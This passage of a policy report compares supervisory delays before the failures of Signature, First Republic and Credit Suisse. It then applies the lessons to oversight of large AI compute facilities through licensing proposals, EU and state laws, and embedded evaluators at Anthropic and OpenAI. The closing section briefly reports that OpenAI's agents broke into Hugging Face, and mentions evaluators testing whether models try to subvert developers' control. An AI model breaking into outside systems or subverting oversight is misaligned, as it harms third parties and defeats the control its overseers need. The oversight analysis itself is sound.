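Even so, the FDIC's actual examination hours came to at least 93 percent of the plan in every cycle from 2017 to 2022 except 2018, and exceeded it in three. But the examiners kept changing, and the hours grew far more slowly than the bank. A shortage of examiners also cannot explain why officials held back a finished governance review, or why senior staff who had the specialist's argument kept the management score at 2.

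The FDIC planned to carry out all six recommendations in its inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* by March 31, 2024. An undated federal page for the review lists one recommendation, on how the agency attracts, keeps and allocates its staff, as still open.

### First Republic: good ratings on a large exposure

First Republic attracted wealthy households, mostly in coastal cities, with cheap mortgages on expensive homes. Many of these loans charged only interest for the first years. The bank had $212.6 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and almost no losses from unpaid loans. It closed on May 1, 2023, and its failure cost the deposit insurance fund $15.6 billion, according to the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank*.

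Supervision of First Republic had none of the faults visible at Signature. From 2018 the FDIC completed every review it had planned and sent 54 letters, generally on time. Nearly all the officials interviewed by internal reviewers thought the team had enough staff, although examination hours fell by 11 percent while the bank doubled in size. The bank was polite and quickly corrected the problems examiners raised.

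FDIC examiners raised very few concerns about First Republic. The agency's internal review of September 2023 lists 16 recommendations it made to the bank between 2018 and 2022. None required First Republic to reduce its interest-rate risk, and the FDIC did not treat any of them as important enough for the board until the bank was already in a run. It rated the bank 2 overall and its management 1.

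First Republic had made long-term loans at low fixed rates and funded them with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time, many of which earned no interest. Managers relied on growth for protection. If new lending and adjustable terms moved about half the loans to current rates each year, income would keep up with the cost of deposits. That worked while rates were low and borrowers refinanced often. When rates rose, borrowers kept their old loans and depositors moved their money to accounts that paid interest.

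First Republic measured its interest rate risk with the same two tools as Silicon Valley Bank. Its estimate of interest income over the next year assumed continued growth, and as late as September 2022 it showed a small gain from higher rates. Its economic value of equity, which left out new business, fell steeply.

| End of | Economic value of equity (billions) | Estimated change if rates rose two more points |
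|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | $16.7 | −12% |
| June 2022 | $13.6 | −33% |
| September 2022 | $8.1 | −82% |
| December 2022 | $6.9 | −117% |

The bank's outer limit for the last column was a fall of 25 percent. By the December estimate, another two-percentage-point rise in interest rates would have cut the economic value of equity by about $8.1 billion (117 percent of $6.9 billion), leaving it about $1.2 billion below zero. At that date the bank's loans and bonds were already worth $27.4 billion less than their book value. Loans accounted for $22.2 billion of that gap, so examiners who looked only at a bank's securities would have missed most of it.

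The FDIC learned in August 2022 that First Republic had exceeded its limits. A review of market and funding risk that September did not mention the breach. In November, examiners read in board minutes that the directors had decided only to monitor the position, and in February 2023 they read that the directors had decided the same about a much larger breach. The examiners planned to lower the score for interest-rate sensitivity in the annual report due that May.

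On May 4, 2022, the FDIC upgraded First Republic's liquidity score from 2 to 1, the top score, although 75 percent of the bank's deposits had been uninsured at the end of 2021. An earlier examination had also found that First Republic changed a model so that about $19 billion of new deposits counted as long-term money. Without the change, the bank would have exceeded its own limits for a severe liquidity crisis. The FDIC's recommendation about the model change was still open when it upgraded the score.

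### Failure to see or failure to escalate?

The inspector general blamed late action. Banking Exchange's *FDIC “Missed Opportunities” in First Republic Bank Supervision* reports the inspector general's finding that the FDIC had missed chances to intervene and lower ratings. This fits the last seven months well, because examiners knew about a serious breach from August 2022 but waited for the annual report.

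For the longer period before that, supervision of First Republic failed mainly because examiners badly underrated weaknesses they had noted. They listed uninsured deposits as a concentration every year, and their plan for 2022 noted that a long slowdown in growth could leave the bank's assets and liabilities mismatched. But they accepted the bank's answer that growth and loyal customers took care of both risks, so they never recorded a problem to escalate.

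A comparison with other banks might have corrected that judgment. In mid-2022, a three-point rise in rates would have cut First Republic's economic value of equity by 50 percent, compared with a median of 4 percent at the large banks the FDIC followed. FDIC headquarters calculated those medians only for the internal review after the failure, so the examiners in San Francisco did not have them. The examiners also had good reason to like the bank, because it answered promptly, its borrowers paid, and its managers had run the same business for decades.

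Earlier action would have helped most in 2021, when First Republic could have sold long-term loans at little or no loss. By late 2022 its main remaining option was to raise capital. It raised $397 million in February 2023, less than 2 percent of the unrealized losses on its loans and bonds. The internal reviewers could not say whether earlier criticism would have saved the bank, but they thought it would have made it less vulnerable.

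Customers withdrew about $25 billion from First Republic on March 10 and $40 billion on March 13. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion to restore confidence, which slowed the run for some weeks. The FDIC lowered the bank's composite rating to 3 on March 31 and to 5 on April 28, after more withdrawals. The second downgrade moved First Republic to less favorable terms at the Federal Reserve, which ended its ability to borrow there, and California closed it the next business day. Lowering a rating during a run can therefore hasten the failure, which is a reason to lower it earlier, while the bank can still adjust.

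First Republic, like Signature, counted as well capitalized at every examination, so the prompt corrective action rule did not apply. The FDIC OIG (2023) suggested that the failure may justify triggers based on something other than capital, as GAO had long proposed.

### Credit Suisse: a supervisor that did take action

Credit Suisse was Switzerland's second-largest bank. In March 2021 it froze about $10 billion of customers' funds tied to the finance company Greensill, and within weeks it lost some $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos could not pay its debts. Customers withdrew about 138 billion francs of deposits in the last quarter of 2022. On March 19, 2023, after another run, the Swiss government arranged the bank's sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs.

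FINMA published its account of the Credit Suisse case in December 2023. From 2018 to 2022 it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank, about one every two and a half weeks, and demanded 382 corrections, 113 of them for risks it classed as high or critical. Since 2012 it had also conducted 43 preliminary investigations, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal complaints, and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. No American supervisor in the cases above took nearly as much formal action before its bank was in crisis.

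It did not change how the bank was run. FINMA concluded that managers had repeatedly failed to carry out their strategy or fix weak risk controls, and had kept paying high bonuses in years of heavy losses. The proceedings were also slow. FINMA announced the outcome of the Greensill case on February 28, 2023, almost two years after the funds froze and less than three weeks before Credit Suisse failed. It ordered senior executives to regularly review the bank's roughly 500 most important business relationships, and required the bank to write down the responsibilities of its 600 highest-ranking employees.

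FINMA argued that it had reached the limits of its legal powers. It cannot fine a bank, and it found it hard to hold individuals to account because Swiss law, unlike British law, did not require banks to assign each area of responsibility to a named senior manager. FINMA asked for the power to fine banks, a similar requirement for Swiss banks to assign responsibilities, and stricter rules on corporate governance.

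Assigning responsibility to named managers seems more useful than fining the bank. Credit Suisse had already paid large penalties abroad, including $2.6 billion in 2014 for helping American customers evade taxes, and the scandals continued. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine. A manager who could be barred from banking has a stronger personal reason to correct a problem.

In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary commission of inquiry held Credit Suisse's directors and managers responsible for the bank's collapse and did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused it. But it criticized FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. The group's parent company had to value its stakes in subsidiaries under stricter accounting rules, and a fall in their value would have reduced its capital. FINMA allowed a "regulatory filter" that kept much of this effect out of the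 calculation, so Credit Suisse could keep reporting that it met its requirements while its foreign subsidiaries were losing value.

The filter weakens FINMA's claim that it lacked the tools. FINMA clearly had authority over capital, and it used that authority to give the bank more leeway. It pressed the bank hard on conduct and controls while relaxing a limit on its exposure, much as the Federal Reserve asked Silicon Valley Bank for better models but let it keep its bonds.

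Swiss reform has been slow. In June 2025 the government proposed to let FINMA impose fines and intervene earlier, and to make named senior managers accountable. It also wanted UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital at the parent company, which UBS opposed as too costly. The public consultation on the capital bill ran until January 2026. At that stage the government expected the law to take effect in 2028 at the earliest, five years after Credit Suisse collapsed.

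### Where each supervisor fell short

| Bank | Main failure | Also present |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Examiners saw the problem but the FDIC did not escalate it | They found the governance weaknesses late, partly for lack of experienced staff |
| First Republic | Examiners underrated the problem and recorded almost nothing to escalate | From August 2022 they knew of a serious breach and waited |
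| Credit Suisse | FINMA escalated, without effect | It eased capital requirements in 2017 |

The delay at Signature closely resembled the one at Silicon Valley Bank, and in both cases an enforcement action was still unfinished when the bank failed. The FDIC, which supervised Signature, has no independent regional banks and did not need the Federal Reserve's consent to act, so the Federal Reserve's divided structure cannot fully explain such delays.

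Credit Suisse shows that making supervisors act sooner and more formally is not always enough. Most of FINMA's proceedings followed a particular scandal and ended in orders that the same management had to carry out. Such orders work if managers are willing and able to comply. Otherwise, the supervisor has to replace the managers or restrict the bank's business while the bank still has time to recover.

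## Why supervisors wait: the cases compared and studies of many banks

At the five American banks, supervisors took between seven months and four and a half years to lower the composite rating after recording the weakness that later brought the bank down. No single explanation fits all of these delays. Good profits and demands for proof best explain why the ratings stayed high, while the need for many officials to agree is a better explanation for why measures stalled after supervisors had decided on them. Studies of thousands of smaller banks show that stricter supervision makes banks admit losses sooner and reduces the cost of each failure, but they offer little evidence about runs on very large banks.

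### Six banks side by side

The table dates each weakness from when supervisors first recorded or learned of it. FINMA does not use CAMELS ratings, so the intervals do not apply to Credit Suisse.

| Bank | Fatal weakness first recorded | First composite downgrade | First informal action on it | First formal action on it | Failure | Record to downgrade | Downgrade to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
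| Washington Mutual | Home loan underwriting, August 2003 | February 27, 2008 | March 17, 2008 | None | September 25, 2008 | 4 years 6 months | 7 months |
| IndyMac | Falling capital ratios and concentrated risks, 2005 | January 17, 2008 | June 20, 2008 | Order presented July 3, 2008, never in effect | July 11, 2008 | 2 to 3 years | 6 months |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Volatile deposits, March 2019 | August 17, 2022 | None; memorandum in draft | None | March 10, 2023 | 3 years 5 months | 7 months |
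| Signature | Breaches of liquidity limits, July 2019 | March 11, 2023 | None | None | March 12, 2023 | 3 years 8 months | 1 day |
| First Republic | Breach of interest-rate limits, August 2022 | March 31, 2023 | None before the run | None before the run | May 1, 2023 | 7 months | 1 month |
| Credit Suisse | Conduct and risk controls, from 2012 on | Does not apply | Reprimands, from 2012 on | Enforcement proceedings, from 2012 on | March 19, 2023 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

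The starting dates involve some judgment. Examiners noted Silicon Valley Bank's volatile deposits in 2019 but still gave its liquidity the top score. Counting from the six findings of November 2021 would shorten its first interval to nine and a half months. The response at First Republic looks fast only because examiners had for years accepted the bank's own view of its interest-rate risk. At Washington Mutual, the March 2008 resolution dealt only with cash, and no document required better lending until the memorandum of September 7.

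All five American banks still had a composite rating of 2 a year before they failed. No agency rated any of them 4 or 5 until the last ten days before failure, and Silicon Valley Bank's rating never got worse than 3. Among the failed banks that three inspectors general reviewed after 2008, the median time between a rating of 4 or 5 and failure was 275 days. These large banks therefore spent much less time under serious supervisory pressure than a typical failing bank.

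The cases differ in what followed the downgrade. OTS had a resolution from Washington Mutual's directors within 19 days, although the bank had written it. IndyMac's memorandum took five months, and Silicon Valley Bank's was still unfinished after nearly seven months. Credit Suisse had faced formal proceedings for years, so a reluctance to use formal powers cannot explain its failure.

### Rival explanations

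Examiners at Washington Mutual said they kept the rating at 2 because the bank was making money. They also hoped it would keep improving. According to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, OTS examiners noted in 2003 that some of the ratings depended on the bank's continued progress. Profits could also explain why supervisors waited at IndyMac and First Republic, whose borrowers kept paying. Profits could explain the delay at Silicon Valley Bank only until August 2022, when supervisors lowered the composite rating while the bank was still profitable, then failed to complete the memorandum. Profits do not explain the delay at Credit Suisse, which had years of heavy losses.

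A related explanation is that supervisors wait until they have enough evidence to prove their case. In November 2021, officials wanted more evidence before they would downgrade Silicon Valley Bank. This burden of proof would also explain why OTS and the FDIC were readier to act on money laundering controls than on lending or liquidity. But supervisors also held back in cases they could have proved. OTS policy called for formal action when a thrift had materially failed to keep earlier commitments. In June 2008, the OTS regional director reported telling Washington Mutual's chief executive that the bank's uncorrected repeat findings were a reason to consider formal action, but OTS chose a memorandum instead.

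Starling blamed the delay at Silicon Valley Bank partly on officials who felt safer doing nothing. Signature fits this explanation too, since senior officials kept its old score despite a specialist's written case for a downgrade. Waiting can also bring blame. Investigators severely criticized OTS, and Congress abolished it, but that blame came only after the failures and fell mostly on the agency. FINMA's many proceedings against Credit Suisse are harder to reconcile with a general fear of acting.

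The evidence that supervisors deferred to the firms they oversaw comes mainly from OTS, which depended on Washington Mutual for fees and allowed IndyMac to backdate capital. The FDIC had more reason to be strict because failures cost its insurance fund money. Other agencies worried more than the FDIC about the disruption a failure causes, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Yet in 2007 the FDIC decided against even a small adjustment to Washington Mutual's premium. In 2023, it was the primary supervisor of both Signature and First Republic, and it still waited even though its own fund was at risk. A financial stake is not enough to make an agency act promptly.

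Unclear authority best explains the unfinished memorandum at Silicon Valley Bank, but it explains little about the delays at OTS or the FDIC, which had simpler chains of command.

Officials may fear that news of an enforcement action will drive away investors, as at IndyMac, or start a run. First Republic's final downgrade shows that the danger is real. But most early measures are confidential, so a lower rating or a memorandum would not have alarmed Washington Mutual's depositors in 2005 or Silicon Valley Bank's in 2021. Fear of a run explains delay only in the last months. Earlier delay increases the risk of a run because a weaker bank is more vulnerable to bad news.

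Political pressure has the least evidence as an explanation for supervisors' delay. The remarks about Washington Mutual's political influence do not show that a politician intervened. At IndyMac, the senator who wrote publicly about the thrift questioned its soundness. Federal Reserve staff felt general pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks, but this was a change of policy rather than a favor to one bank.

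### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a bank will fail with probability p unless supervisors intervene. Intervening avoids a loss of L if the bank would have failed, and costs C in any case. Society gains from acting when:

p × L > C

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) puts the average cost of a failure to the FDIC at 23 percent of the bank's assets. For Harbor Bank, the invented bank with $1 billion in assets, that is $230 million. Suppose early action would avoid $100 million of this and would cost $10 million in staff time, consultants and lost lending. Supervisors should then act once the chance of failure exceeds 10 percent.

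The official in charge doesn't pay the $230 million or the $10 million, but does bear personal costs. Let F be the blame for waiting if the bank fails, A the blame for intervening if the bank would have survived, and R the embarrassment of contradicting an earlier good rating. An official who considers only these costs acts when:

p × F > (1 − p) × A + R

With invented scores for blame, the thresholds are:

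| What the decision-maker weighs | Acts when the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|
| Society's costs and benefits | 10% |
| 6 points of blame for a failure, 3 for a needless intervention | 33% |
| The same, but only 3 points for a failure because the official may have left by then | 50% |
| The same, plus 1 point for contradicting an earlier rating | 67% |

For the last row, the condition is 3p > 3(1 − p) + 1, which gives 6p > 4, or p > 67 percent. The official judges the risk correctly and is neither lazy nor corrupt, but waits while the risk rises from 10 to 67 percent.

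The official's condition does not include L or C. If Harbor Bank were 200 times larger, the loss to society would be far greater, but the official would not act sooner unless the personal blame for a failure also grew.

The third row reflects an argument by Edward Kane, an economist who studied the savings and loan crisis. He treated supervisors as agents who are supposed to protect taxpayers but also have their own careers to consider. Officials who expect to leave within a few years gain by keeping a weak bank open and its losses hidden, because their successors will have to deal with the failure. The lenient accounting of the early 1980s and IndyMac's backdated capital both fit this argument.

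Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor's *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993) provides the reasoning behind the last row. In their model, a supervisor wants a reputation for monitoring banks well. Closing a bank suggests the earlier monitoring was poor, so the supervisor closes it later than would be best for society. Something similar happened at Silicon Valley Bank in November 2021, when officials hesitated partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier.

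Waiting can also be the right choice for society, because supervisors learn more with time. Suppose Harbor Bank has a 20 percent chance of failing, and intervening now would cost $10 million and prevent $100 million in losses if the bank would otherwise fail. Acting now is worth 0.2 × $100 million − $10 million, or $10 million. Suppose also that in a year officials will know for certain whether the bank is going to fail, and can intervene only if it is. If $40 million of the loss is still avoidable then, waiting is worth 0.2 × ($40 million − $10 million), or $6 million, so they should act now. If $70 million is still avoidable, waiting is worth $12 million and is the better choice.

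The case for waiting therefore depends on how quickly supervisors lose the chance to limit the loss. At Silicon Valley Bank they lost it within months, as interest rates rose and the bank removed its hedges in the spring and summer of 2022. The case is weaker still because officials rarely learn anything for certain in a year.

Nobody has measured A, F or R. The model also assumes that officials judge the risk correctly, and at First Republic they did not.

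### State and federal examiners at the same banks

If officials' incentives matter, two agencies with different incentives should treat the same bank differently. Comparing strict agencies with lenient ones would not test this, because banks choose their charters and a risky bank may seek a lenient supervisor.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, solved this problem by using a rule from the 1990s. State and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, so that the banks don't face two examinations a year. Because the calendar determines whose turn it is, federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

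From 1996 through 2010, federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised ratings more often, undoing some of the federal downgrades. The gap was largest for the management score, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Some banks tidied their accounts before a federal visit, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

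The arrangement might be efficient if state examiners did a quick check and federal examiners a thorough one. Agarwal and colleagues rejected this explanation because state examiners reversed federal decisions. The gap also widened when the local economy was weak, which is when thorough examinations are most useful.

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and the assets of their failed banks sold at larger discounts. Banks were also more likely to fail later when the two agencies' ratings of them were further apart. These results suggest that leniency delays corrections, although a weak state economy could cause both lenient ratings and bank failures.

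Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of state leniency. State agencies were also more lenient where they lacked money and trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Their 2012 version had still named capture by the industry as part of the explanation, so the evidence on motives is less settled than the evidence on ratings. It suggests that state officials were lenient because they worried about local borrowers and jobs, which is a milder kind of deference than critics saw at OTS.

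### More attention, and almost none

Supervisors spend more time on large and risky banks, so simply comparing banks by the attention they receive would make attention look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the Federal Reserve's twelve districts to get around this problem. A bank may be one of the largest in its district while a very similar bank in another district ranks much lower. Federal Reserve records show that examiners spend more hours on the top-ranked bank, even after the researchers account for size, complexity and risk.

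The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 percent fewer nonperforming loans relative to their lending than their matched banks. A 20 percent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility, which reduced default risk about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital would. The difference was larger in downturns. The top-ranked banks were about as profitable as the others and did not grow significantly more slowly.

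These results support the view that examiners' routine work makes banks safer, even without a formal order. Hirtle and colleagues could not determine which part of that work had this effect. They also could not rule out that being a leading local bank makes a firm more cautious for reasons other than supervision.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied the effects of a sudden loss of supervisors. In September 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank for five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and only two of those who stayed worked in the field. Those two divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the savings and loan crisis, three thrifts per supervisor was considered a normal maximum.

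The thrifts faced the same rules as thrifts elsewhere, and the move had nothing to do with their condition. Over the next two years, they raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than thrifts in other districts did. By the end of 1985, the difference exceeded 7 points. For a thrift with $100 million in assets, that is $7 million of additional risky investments. Thrifts then had capital of about 3.5 percent of assets on average, so losing half of the $7 million would have wiped out such a thrift's capital.

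Early in 1986, other districts sent 250 examiners and supervisors for six weeks. Risk stopped increasing when they arrived, although they knew little about the individual thrifts.

Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the effect, even though the district included Texas and Louisiana. The effect also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, where oil mattered equally little. Similar commercial banks in the district, under a different supervisor, showed no such change. In the version published in 2021, Kandrac and Schlusche also found that the loss of oversight made failures more likely and more costly, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

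This supports the view that the shortage of examiners at Signature did harm. But the Little Rock case involved the loss of almost all supervision, so it is a poor guide to the effect of filling a few vacancies.

### Failing banks since 2000

Correia and colleagues studied confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations at about 10,000 commercial banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of these banks failed. Supervisors usually anticipated a failure in the year before it happened, but less often earlier than that.

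| Composite rating | All banks | Within five years of failure | Within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 89% | 52% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 or 5 | 3% | 37% | 87% |

Supervisors' ratings predicted failures very accurately one year ahead, but they predicted failures further ahead less well than simple financial ratios did. This pattern fits what happened at Washington Mutual and IndyMac, though the study does not cover them because they were thrifts. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic were exceptions, since all three were still rated 2 a year before they failed.

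Ratings predict failure accurately a year ahead partly because supervisors who rate a bank 5 also help decide when to close it. The FDIC prefers to close banks on Fridays, and all but 28 of the 557 failures since 2000 fell on that day. But Washington Mutual closed on a Thursday, Signature on a Sunday and First Republic on a Monday, which suggests that depositors determined the timing.

Examiners also help produce the numbers used to justify closing a bank. Banks were much more likely to correct their financial reports after an examination. In the five years before failure, the ratio of equity to assets fell by about 9 percentage points, and about 4 of those points followed such corrections. In a revised version of their paper, Correia and colleagues stress that closures depend on reported equity, which supervision partly determines. A lenient examiner can therefore delay both the reported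 fall in equity and the measures that depend on it.

Even very good ratings produce many false alarms. A model based on ratings caught about 75 percent of failures within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of other banks. Suppose 20 of 10,000 banks fail in a year. The model would catch 15 of them and wrongly flag up to 100 others, so a flagged bank's chance of failing could be as low as 13 percent. That is above Harbor Bank's social threshold of 10 percent but far below the official's threshold of 33 percent or more. Some of the false alarms may be banks that survived because supervisors intervened.

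### The effect of stricter supervision in a crisis

To find out whether strictness itself changes outcomes, Correia and colleagues used the same rotation between state and federal examiners as Agarwal and colleagues. They studied about 3,600 small banks as of Lehman Brothers' collapse in September 2008. Banks last examined by the state were due for a federal examination next, just as losses were mounting. An early federal examination also led to more scrutiny for the rest of the crisis, because overstretched supervisors concentrated on banks they already considered troubled.

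| Outcome through 2013 | Effect of stricter supervision | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Composite rating | 0.22 points worse | 2.05 |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 5.7 percentage points higher | 18% |
| Chance of failure | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to failure | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the FDIC as a share of a failed bank's assets | 9.2 percentage points lower | 22% |

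Stricter supervision led to more failures because examiners made banks admit losses and closed those that were insolvent. Failures under stricter supervision cost less, partly because the banks had paid lower dividends and had less time to gamble. Faster closure accounts for at most about a third of the saving. The figures on speed and cost come from only 116 failed banks, and the cost estimate is weakly significant.

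The lower cost is per failure, so the FDIC's total cost remains uncertain. Suppose 2 of every 100 equal-sized banks fail under lenient supervision and cost the fund 27 percent of their assets, while 5 fail under strict supervision and cost 18 percent. The total is 54 percent of one bank's assets under lenient supervision and 90 percent under strict supervision. The study does not settle the argument over the additional closures. Supporters of patience could argue that some of those banks would have recovered, while supporters of strictness could answer that some banks still open in 2013 were weak and harming the economy by lending badly.

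Strictly supervised banks also lent less, including to businesses whose loans had performed relatively well. In *The Death of a Regulator*, however, Granja and Leuz (2017) found that the stricter agencies that replaced OTS led banks to correct weak management and lending practices, and that these banks lent more. Timing may explain the difference. In a crisis, recognizing losses uses up capital that banks need for new loans, while better management brings benefits over several years.

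In *Weekend Reading*, Scott (2026) asked whether the supervision that Correia and colleagues describe is "palliative care or preventative medicine." Scott runs Starling, the firm reviewing Silicon Valley Bank for the Federal Reserve, so he has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. There is strong evidence that supervisors manage banks well once losses are visible. The six cases concern the earlier years, when a bank can still change course cheaply.

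### How much depends on the examiner

In a newer study, Beyhaghi, Chae, Curti and Gerlach asked whether examiners know anything that outsiders do not. According to Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), they found that ratings mostly reflect public data but that examiners add information of their own, especially when they visit the bank and work nearby. They also found that tougher examiners affected banks' risk-taking and growth.

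Tomy (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks & Bank Supervision as Information Production*, identified examiners' discretion as the theme connecting this study with the work of Correia and colleagues. If a rating depends on who examines the bank, a change of team can reveal an old problem, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 and at Signature in 2022, when senior examiners reviewed its governance. Rotating examiners might therefore catch more problems, although constant turnover also slowed the work at Signature.

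### Which questions the studies can answer

| Study | Banks | What differed between them | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | State-chartered, mostly small, 1996 to 2010 | Whether a state or federal examiner led | Whether the stricter rating was the right one |
| Hirtle and colleagues | Bank holding companies, including large ones | Examiners' hours | Which supervisory measures reduced risk |
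| Kandrac and Schlusche | Federally chartered thrifts, 1981 to 1985 | Loss of nearly all supervisors | The effect of modest changes in staff |
| Correia and colleagues, effects of strictness | State-chartered, under $10 billion in assets, 2008 to 2013 | An early federal examination | Large banks and the total cost |

Together, these studies are strong evidence that supervision has an effect and that ratings do not simply follow the facts. They measure the results of leniency much better than the reasons for it. Only Agarwal and colleagues tested motives directly, but they compared state agencies with federal ones, and federal agencies were slow in all five American cases. None of the studies isolates the effect of earlier enforcement at a large bank with mostly uninsured deposits. At such a bank, a strict examiner might prevent a run by forcing an early correction or start one by revealing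 a loss.

### Selection and hindsight

The strongest objection to the case studies is that investigators choose banks because they failed. Supervisors cannot publicize the banks they saved, because findings and ratings are confidential. If 1,000 banks received warnings like Signature's and 990 corrected the problem, the public would read only about the other ten. In Correia and colleagues' data, 94 percent of banks rated 4 and 70 percent of those rated 5 were still open three years later, so an official who gives a troubled bank more time will usually not see it fail.

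Hindsight adds to the problem because reviewers know which warning mattered. At the start of 2023, Silicon Valley Bank had many open supervisory findings about technology and one about interest rates. First Republic is the clearest case for caution in judging supervisors by hindsight, because it had given its examiners good reasons to trust it.

The objection is much weaker where supervisors missed their own deadlines or failed to carry out their own decisions. The Federal Reserve's memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank and the FDIC's governance letter to Signature would have been slow even if the banks had survived.

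Some of the doubts also date from well before the failures. In a 2007 risk assessment, OTS examiners called Washington Mutual's management satisfactory but questioned whether it could correct the persistent weaknesses in home lending, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators ignored ills at IndyMac* reports that an FDIC examiner warned OTS in 2006 about one of the thrift's sources of borrowed money. These records show that officials were worried at the time, but not how often they had the same worries about banks that survived.

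The official reviews compared failed banks with surviving ones on a few measures, such as First Republic's exposure to higher interest rates and Silicon Valley Bank's number of open findings. The statistical studies go further because they follow both surviving and failing banks, but they are based on ratings and public enforcement actions rather than the findings themselves.

A direct test would start with every bank that received a serious liquidity finding in 2019 and record, through 2023, when each one fixed the problem and when supervisors escalated. The agencies have the records. If nearly all the banks fixed the problem without further pressure, the FDIC's patience with Signature would look like a reasonable policy that failed in one case, but if many did not, it would look like a general habit of waiting.

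## What the cases mean for supervisors of large AI computing facilities

At the end of 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a safety license to run a large compute facility. The AI industry's closest equivalent to bank supervision is a set of voluntary agreements under which outside researchers work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers. The researchers can look for problems and publish much of what they find, but they cannot make either company fix anything. A government supervisor could have the power to order fixes, but American bank supervisors had that power and used it late.

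### Proposals for licenses and resident inspectors

A government can supervise the company that develops a model, the facility that houses the chips, or both. Most proposals so far concern developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and withdraw the license of any company that broke safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September.

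In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report regularly on large training runs and on the computing clusters they owned. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sent the department suggestions on testing and security. The department proposed the rule to carry out a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the rule was final.

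In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give resident outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

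A facility supervisor would watch somewhat different things than a bank supervisor: who rents the chips, how large the training runs are, whether thieves could copy a model, and whether anyone checks what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) do there. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organization Apollo Research, explains the main reason for watching continuously. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally, long before the public can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

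In 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing, saying that training costs fall too fast for a government to enforce a license for long and that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies. The cost argument is weaker against supervising the largest sites, which will stay expensive, than against licensing every model above a fixed level of ability.

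Gyges objects that resident evaluators are too weak, because METR is understaffed and has close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) raises the more basic problem that evaluators have little to audit against. No one has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and developers do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify.

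### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines. The act does not provide for licensing facilities or stationing inspectors in them.

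Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that closed Signature Bank. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

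### Resident assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and compared the arrangement to that of resident inspectors at the largest banks.

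OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Team or length | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, safety practices and incidents | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
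| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
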